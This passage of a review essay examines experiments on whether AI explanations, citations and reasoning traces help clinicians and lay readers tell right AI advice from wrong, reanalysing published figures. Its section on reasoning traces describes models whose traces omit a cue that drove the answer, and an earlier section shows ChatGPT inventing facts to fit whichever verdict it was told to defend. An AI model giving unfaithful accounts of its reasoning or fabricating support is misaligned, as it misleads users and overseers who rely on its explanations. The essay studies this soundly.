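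Designers can also withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians with a model built in the same way. Hiding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage overall but led clinicians to miss more diseases. The experimenters used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and a hospital would not have those in advance.

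### Explained advice on prescriptions

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), fair (0.5) or the worst (0), and a participant's score was the rating of the drug they picked. The experimenters simulated the AI and made one recommendation in three wrong. A wrong recommendation might be venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease.

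Each participant saw recommendations with no explanation and with three kinds of explanation. The placebo explanation stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history. The third gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
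|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any advice, participants averaged 0.357. Wrong advice lowered their scores significantly and right advice did not significantly raise them.

Jacobs and colleagues found that participants scored significantly lower with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation than with no advice (p = .004), and concluded that explanations can make overreliance worse. But this comparison combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the wrong advice. Scores were only 0.036 lower with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation than with wrong advice alone. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true effect of the explanation could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.03. The placebo scores also don't suggest that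 the mere presence of an explanation made people more compliant.

The psychiatrists also resisted good advice. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 0.667, nearly twice what participants scored with its help. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, while those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. Participants who were more familiar with machine learning were also slightly more confident and scored slightly lower.

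In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. For some cases the doctors saw only its suggested doses, and for others they also saw which features of the patient had mattered most.

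Explaining the AI's advice did not detectably increase its influence on doctors' prescriptions. Unexplained advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and explained advice shifted it by 85. For the other drug, the two shifts were the same. Experts do not agree on the right doses for sepsis, so the study cannot show whether the doctors were right to change them.

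The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed explained advice. Some commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a difficulty for designers of such explanations, because an AI is valuable partly for finding patterns doctors don't know about, and a faithful explanation of such a pattern may look wrong to them.

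### Correct advice on X-rays

Explanations can help professionals accept good advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed chest X-rays to 222 physicians, who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a correct suggested diagnosis, and some also had an annotation marking where the problem was visible.

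Annotations raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = .042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant (p = .12). The advice was always right, so a physician's accuracy equalled their acceptance rate, and the study cannot show whether annotations helped physicians judge the advice more accurately or just led them to accept more of it.

Annotations might still help people judge the advice, because they show a physician where in the image to look for the problem, whereas a list of influential features offers nothing comparable to check. Heat maps also improved the work of factory workers and radiologists in experiments by Senoner and colleagues.

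The study by Gaube and colleagues is weaker evidence that only non-experts benefit. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises it as showing that less experienced clinicians gained most and experienced experts did not gain significantly. But the study grouped physicians by specialty, not experience, and the two groups' gains differ by only 2.3 points. On the hardest case, annotations seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

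A heat map may add little when the AI's prediction has already helped. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant.

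### Nurses planning shifts

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the 2026 eye-tracking study, involved 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers who planned shifts. They reviewed six suggested shift-plan changes with explanations and six without. A rule-based program made the suggestions, and each explanation was a short phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing".

Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without (p = .73). Their confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without (p = .89). Yet 11 of the 16 participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on explained advice.

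With explanations, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. The experimenters suggest that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking. That is possible, but reading the extra text also takes time, which lowers the share left for the plan. The experimenters did not count acceptance separately for good and bad suggestions, so it is unclear whether spending less time on the plan did any harm. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

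The same staff had trouble reading the AI's forecasts of staffing needs, which showed uncertainty as a shaded band around a line. When asked which days were most uncertain, they often picked the days where the band was highest instead of widest. A note on how to read the chart did not eliminate this mistake. Knowing how to run a ward did not prepare them to read the band, and medical training may likewise not prepare clinicians to read a heat map.

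### Experience and wrong advice

Experience offers some protection from wrong advice, even when the advice comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

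The same difference appears with explanations written by language models. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises Xu and colleagues' study of skin diagnoses. Such explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

Experts can do much better than the advice they receive. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) chose six difficult decisions on which an AI system performed poorly. Critical-care physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations.

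Resistance may weaken when the AI offers evidence that looks good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions, first alone and then with an answer from an AI system called CORA. CORA used the language model Llama 4 Scout and cited medical sources. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

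The next table covers only the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Physician switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

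Given the chance, physicians were about four times as likely to make a helpful change as a harmful one when no citation seemed supportive, but only 1.2 times as likely when one did. Their agreement after a citation had convinced them was therefore a weak indicator of whether CORA was right.

Relying on the citations was still reasonable, because answers that seemed well supported were usually right. There were also few wrong answers, and the experimenters did not assign citations at random. Some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Every physician saw citations, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from them rather than from the answers alone.

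### What written cases can show about practice

With written cases, experimenters can give many clinicians the same patients and change only the explanation. Such studies are good for testing whether an explanation has an effect, but less good for estimating how much harm wrong advice would do in a hospital.

Unlike doctors on a ward, the intensive-care doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues had no patient in front of them, so they could not watch the response to treatment. They took about 80 seconds per case. On a ward, a doctor can repeat an examination or ask a colleague, which gives more chances to catch a mistake, but interruptions and tiredness may make mistakes harder to catch.

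AI advice also influences physicians in physical simulations, which are closer to a ward than written cases are. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, published in 2024, physicians examined a mannequin and gave prescriptions to an experimenter playing the bedside nurse. In a similar simulation from 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice.

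The other difference is how often the AI is wrong. Half of the AI cases in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from biased models, a third of the antidepressant recommendations were wrong, and so were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study. Let $b$ be the share of predictions that come from a biased model. If the effects that Jabbour and colleagues measured stay the same whatever $b$ is, the average effect of unexplained predictions on accuracy, in percentage points, is

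$$2.9(1-b) - 11.3\,b$$

This is positive as long as $b$ is below about 20%, or about 33% with heat maps. A model that is rarely biased could therefore improve diagnosis on average and still do serious harm in the cases where it is biased.

These effects may depend on how often the AI is wrong, since people may become wary if they see frequent mistakes and stop checking if they rarely see one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with a much lower error rate, though its figures concern AI assistance in general, not explanations. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those.

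In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so the AI led pathologists from a right diagnosis to a wrong one at most 12 times, a tiny share of all the diagnoses. But the unassisted diagnosis was right in no more than 39 of the 120 cases, so pathologists gave up at least 31% of the right diagnoses that the AI contradicted, compared with 35% for the dermatology physicians. The AI did little harm to the pathologists' diagnoses mainly because it was seldom wrong. There is no sign that pathologists were much better than the dermatology physicians at resisting wrong advice.

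## Explanations and reasoning traces written by language models

Most of the professionals in these studies saw heat maps, lists of features or short phrases that a separate method or an experimenter had produced. A language model writes its own reasons, and it usually follows an answer with a supporting paragraph even if nobody asked for one. The person judging the answer therefore reads an argument from the same system that may have got it wrong.

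### What changes when a model writes its own reasons

An explanation written by a language model is an argument about the subject, not a description of the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" to mean supporting details about why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it. Readers can look up the claims a written explanation makes about the world, whereas a Shapley value contains no such claims. The argument can also be sound without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, as when the model gives a valid proof.

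The disadvantage of written explanations is that a model can invent facts to support its answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third when told to explain why the claim was true, and fifth when told to explain why it was false. Each explanation was fluent and supported its verdict, so someone who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt it, whereas a heat map of a faulty image classifier can at least look odd.

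Training may make this worse. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between responses, and psychologists have found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues expect these preferences to shape what the models write.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues asked 80 people, recruited through the website Prolific, whether claims were true or false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 had no help, and the other four groups saw different material:

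- ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia;
- ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs;
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false;
- the paragraphs together with the verdict and its explanation.

The model, GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict 78% of the time. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% with the model's explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the paragraphs, so on these figures the explanation looks like the better tool.

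The results look different when split by whether ChatGPT was right. The table's last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which participants agreed with right verdicts divided by the rate at which they agreed with wrong ones.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 1.20 |
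| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 1.72 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.34 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 1.66 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.53 |

People who read a wrong explanation agreed with it 65% of the time. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. The judgments of people who read the paragraphs themselves, without seeing ChatGPT's verdicts, best separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

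In this study, which is often cited as evidence that explanations cause overreliance, no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation. A bare verdict might have misled people just as much. The size of the harm is also uncertain. Si and colleagues describe the fall from 49% to 35% as significant, but with 16 people per group, their averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss of about 31 points to a gain of about 3.

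Judging by their comments, 41% of the participants who read only the explanation and rejected a wrong one had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. Readers can't catch an error this way when the wrong explanation is consistent, as it was for Joe Torre.

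### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so experimenters can read off the probability of the option it chose. Users normally see only the text. In an illustration in the paper, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46% and a reader assigns it 95%.

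In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with answers and ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

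Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the experimenters deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM2. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident even without an explanation. That overconfidence would not affect the AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

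A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation. Some responses stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Others added a short or a long explanation, with medians of 34 and 115 words for GPT-3.5. Short explanations made readers more confident in the answers than no explanation did, and long ones made them more confident still. But the long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

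Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers' confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. Because this was a reanalysis of existing responses, it estimates the effect of matching wording to confidence but does not test it directly.

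Even with matching wording, readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because readers lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People in the census-income task had the same difficulty. This difficulty matters less to a reviewer who can send a doubtful answer to someone else.

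### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Unlike the two studies above, Kim and colleagues compared how often people accepted a plain answer and the same answer with an explanation. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and noticed that participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the text contradicted itself. They then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity AI. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources.

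Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a language model's explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, but explanations also helped people when the answer was right. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. Sources therefore raised the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which people accept right answers divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Explanations raised both rates, so the ratio could have risen or fallen, and the direction of the effects alone doesn't show whether people's judgement got better or worse.

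In this experiment, people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The finding therefore depends on three questions, but it agrees with the comments in the ChatGPT study and with the high detection rate for the contradictions that Park and colleagues planted.

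In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), participants clicked on one or more of the sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit came more from the credibility of the sources, which the experimenters had vetted, than from what participants read there. If so, sources could also make a wrong answer more credible. This happened to dermatology physicians using CORA, who usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

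Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the task, which made it easier to read. They recruited 208 crowd workers, who each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open language model. Everyone saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was uncertain (such as a disagreement between the two documents), and a third read neither. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment.

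Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. Those who had explanations used the documents less, much as the nurses in the eye-tracking study looked less at the shift plan. Participants went back to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. They tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the documents if they trusted it less.

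Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true. In the pilot sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the experimenters changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. This change limits what the experiment can show about reliance, because choosing more research is not the same as rejecting the AI's verdict. The pilot also suggests that people who have time and the evidence may not need the AI's explanation.

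### Why a reasoning trace need not describe the computation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The model takes in the trace as it writes the answer, so the trace can affect what the answer is. This makes a trace seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards.

A reasoning trace can affect the model's answer and still be an incomplete or inaccurate description of how the model reached it. The model chooses each word through a large computation across its many layers, and only the chosen word appears in the text. The trace may omit something in the question that influenced the answer. Training that rewards a correct final answer does not require the steps before it to be a true account.

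Suppose an exam question includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model derives B from a series of formulas and never mentions the professor. If it answers C when the remark is removed, the remark was a cause of its original answer and the trace left it out. The derivation may look reasonable, and even a careful reader could discover the omission only by changing the question.

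Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that found models are not always faithful to their reasoning traces. They also cite experiments in which meaningless traces still led to correct answers, and work that found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. Researchers have not settled how best to measure faithfulness. One chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests how reliable the existing measures are.

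Many users never see the trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead. A summary can leave out hesitations and abandoned attempts, so it may be easier to read but even further than the trace from what the model computed.

### Exam problems that readers could not check

An unfaithful trace might still help a reader decide whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in May 2026, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting that they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model whose full traces are available.

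Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The experimenters assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw the answer with an explanation that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In one group the explanation argued only for the answer, and in the other it argued both for and against it.

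| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

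Palod and colleagues found that, compared with the answer alone, a trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but raised it much more for right ones. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures do not support this conclusion for traces, though they fit it better for one-sided explanations.

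The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. This measure contains the same information as the likelihood ratio. Because half of the answers were wrong,

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{a_w}{a_c + a_w} = \frac{1}{1 + a_c/a_w}$$

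where $a_c$ and $a_w$ are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A condition with a higher likelihood ratio therefore always has less false trust. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the answer-only group had the highest rate, and attributes it to participants' limited knowledge. But that is the baseline against which the explanations should be judged, and all four did better.

A separate table in the paper gives the accuracy $A$ of participants' judgements and their recall, which is another name for $a_c$. With half of the answers wrong, these determine the acceptance of wrong answers:

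$$a_w = 1 + a_c - 2A$$

By this calculation, participants accepted wrong answers 53% of the time when they saw the answer alone, 55% with a trace, 52% with a summary, 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments for and against. They accepted right answers 61% of the time with the answer alone and 76% with a trace. These figures differ from the directly reported rates by less than 1.5 points. The percentages in the two tables fit group sizes that differ by one person in four of the five conditions, so one analysis probably left those people out. The calculated likelihood ratios are 1.14 for the answer alone and 1.38 with a trace, which support the same conclusion.

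The evidence that traces helped is weak. Palod and colleagues compared every condition with the two-sided explanation and never tested a trace against the answer alone. If all judgements were independent, the rise in acceptance of right answers could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points, and the change in acceptance of wrong answers could range from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. The true ranges are probably wider, because each person judged several answers. The study did not find that traces led people to accept more wrong answers, but it does not rule this out.

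The paper's significant results concern the two-sided explanation. People who saw it judged answers more accurately than people who saw the answer alone (p = .032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read a one-sided argument (p = .017). However, the paper reports simpler estimates of both differences, and their 95% intervals include zero. The analysis included 12 tests of participants' judgements, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

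### Helpful explanations and unhelpful traces

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5% of the time for the full trace. A different model had written the one-sided argument after seeing R1's answer, so the argument had no connection to how R1 produced that answer, and the ratings therefore measured how plausible the explanations seemed.

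The published percentages also make it possible to work out how participants treated traces that they found helpful and those that they did not.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 1.05 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 2.3 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones almost only when they found the trace unhelpful. They may have taken an unconvincing trace as a sign of a mistake. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

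The full trace also did well among participants who said they could not solve the problem, the group for whom Palod and colleagues had designed the test. Their judgements were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a trace. These subgroups are small, and the difference between the last two is negligible. A trace may help because it includes expressions of doubt and second attempts, which a one-sided argument omits, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

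The experimenters selected R1's answers so that half were wrong, which may have made participants read the traces more critically than everyday users would.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Two-sided explanations had the highest likelihood ratio in the exam study and a higher one than one-sided explanations in the ChatGPT study. They worked differently in the two experiments. In the ChatGPT study, Si and colleagues showed both arguments without a verdict, so participants had to choose a side. Many compared how convincing the arguments were, and in 27% of the written comments participants said that both sides supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes called a claim true even when told to argue that it was false, which gave readers a useful clue.

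Palod and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer and then reasons why it might be right or wrong. The reasons against it did not have to identify a real error. In the paper's printed example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Compared with people who saw only the answer, participants who also saw the reasons accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Reasons like those in the example could make readers more cautious without giving them any information about the particular answer, but general caution would not lead them to accept more right answers.

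Both studies also found a cost. Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguing both sides reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones, by 14 and 21 points in the ChatGPT study and by 6.3 and 11.1 points in the exam study. Write $d_c$ and $d_w$ for these two reductions and $p$ for the AI's accuracy. Switching to two-sided explanations improves the accuracy of people's decisions only if

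$$p < \frac{d_w}{d_c + d_w}$$

The limit is 60% in the ChatGPT study and about 64% in the exam study. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so readers lost more by doubting its correct verdicts than they gained by doubting its wrong ones. R1's answers were right half the time by design, which favoured the two-sided explanation.

A reviewer whose job is to find errors may accept rejecting more right verdicts, but this problem grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, and readers behave as they did in the ChatGPT study. With one-sided explanations, they would reject about 18 of the wrong verdicts and 124 of the right ones. With arguments for both sides, they would reject about 28 wrong verdicts and 257 right ones. Somebody would then have to check 285 rejected verdicts instead of 142 to find 10 more errors, and readers would still accept 22 wrong verdicts.

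## Pooled results and the conditions under which explanations help

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to give a clear answer on their own. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Several research teams have done this for AI advice, but they did not all make the same comparison. To measure what an explanation adds, they have to compare explained advice with unexplained advice. Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

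### Performance with and without explanations

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no effect on people's performance. The analysis appeared in May 2022, before ChatGPT, so it does not cover later experiments with explanations written by chatbots.

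Explanations may increase overreliance even when pooled results show no effect on performance. On the beer reviews, for example, total accuracy barely changed, although people seemed to accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone by 0.23, so there was no complementary performance.

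| | Number of results | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

Neither difference between the rows is significant, but the estimates are imprecise. If we treat the two rows as independent, the difference in the last column could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.31 to a gain of about 0.23. The rows also mix different tasks and participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about explanations than a comparison within the same experiments.

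Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and confidence scores, neither of which made a significant difference on average. But the results varied far more than chance would produce, so an average near zero could combine explanations that help with others that do harm, and it would still be useful to know which are which.

People's own ability seems to matter more. People working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. In one of the pooled experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, people judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an AI that was also right 73% of the time.

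Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. But part of the contrast with situations where the AI is more accurate comes from the standard people had to beat. AI help improved people's performance in both situations. It helped more when the AI was better than they were (0.74 against 0.40), but not enough for them to match the AI. The gain from a less accurate AI is more informative. Following such an AI at random would make people less accurate, so these people must have had some idea of which advice to take.

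### A newer analysis of generative AI

The same team later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

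This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = .002). Explanations from language models may be more useful than the older charts and highlights because they often contain facts that a reader can use. But two other readings are less favourable. If an AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that makes them accept more of its answers, right or wrong, also raises their scores. Experimenters may also provide explanations more often for decisions than for creative work, and the AI's lead over people in these studies was largest on decisions.

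The 2026 analysis cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result as exploratory, did not correct it for the number of features they tested, and report no similar advantage over the better of the person or the AI working alone. They also found larger gains over people alone in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. They checked the AI agents' work on 30 papers at each stage.

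Another recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), uses data from 4,589 participants to compare explained AI support with unaided decisions. The measured effect therefore includes the effect of the AI's advice as well as that of the explanation.

### Why more trust is not evidence of better judgement

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled results on trust instead of performance. They searched for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 of 1,305. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but on the scale they give later in the paper, correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak.

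Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used interviews or observation. People who like a system may rate it as both more understandable and more trustworthy, so the two ratings could correlate even if explanations had no effect on trust.

Even a well-designed experiment that measures only trust can't show whether the trust was deserved. In the invented figures below, three explanations raise overall acceptance of an AI's advice by the same amount. The AI is right 75% of the time.

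| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 2.0 |
| Explanation B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Explanation C | 66% | 82% | 70% | 0.8 |

Explanation A makes people better judges of the advice, B makes them more likely to accept it whether or not it is right, and C misleads them. Researchers who recorded only total acceptance could not tell the three apart, even if they added a questionnaire whose scores rose with acceptance. Atf and Lewis draw a related distinction between trust, a person's attitude, and trustworthiness, a property of the system. Their correlation concerns only trust.

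### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They ran two preregistered experiments with people who inspect images for a living. In both, the AI scored each image from 0 to 100, where a low score meant a suspected fault. One condition showed only the score, and the other added a heat map of the image areas behind it.

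In a 2021 study, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had about ten seconds per image and could see a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In a 2024 study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on faulty and on healthy images, because always answering "no fault" would score 86% on ordinary accuracy in both tasks.

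| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
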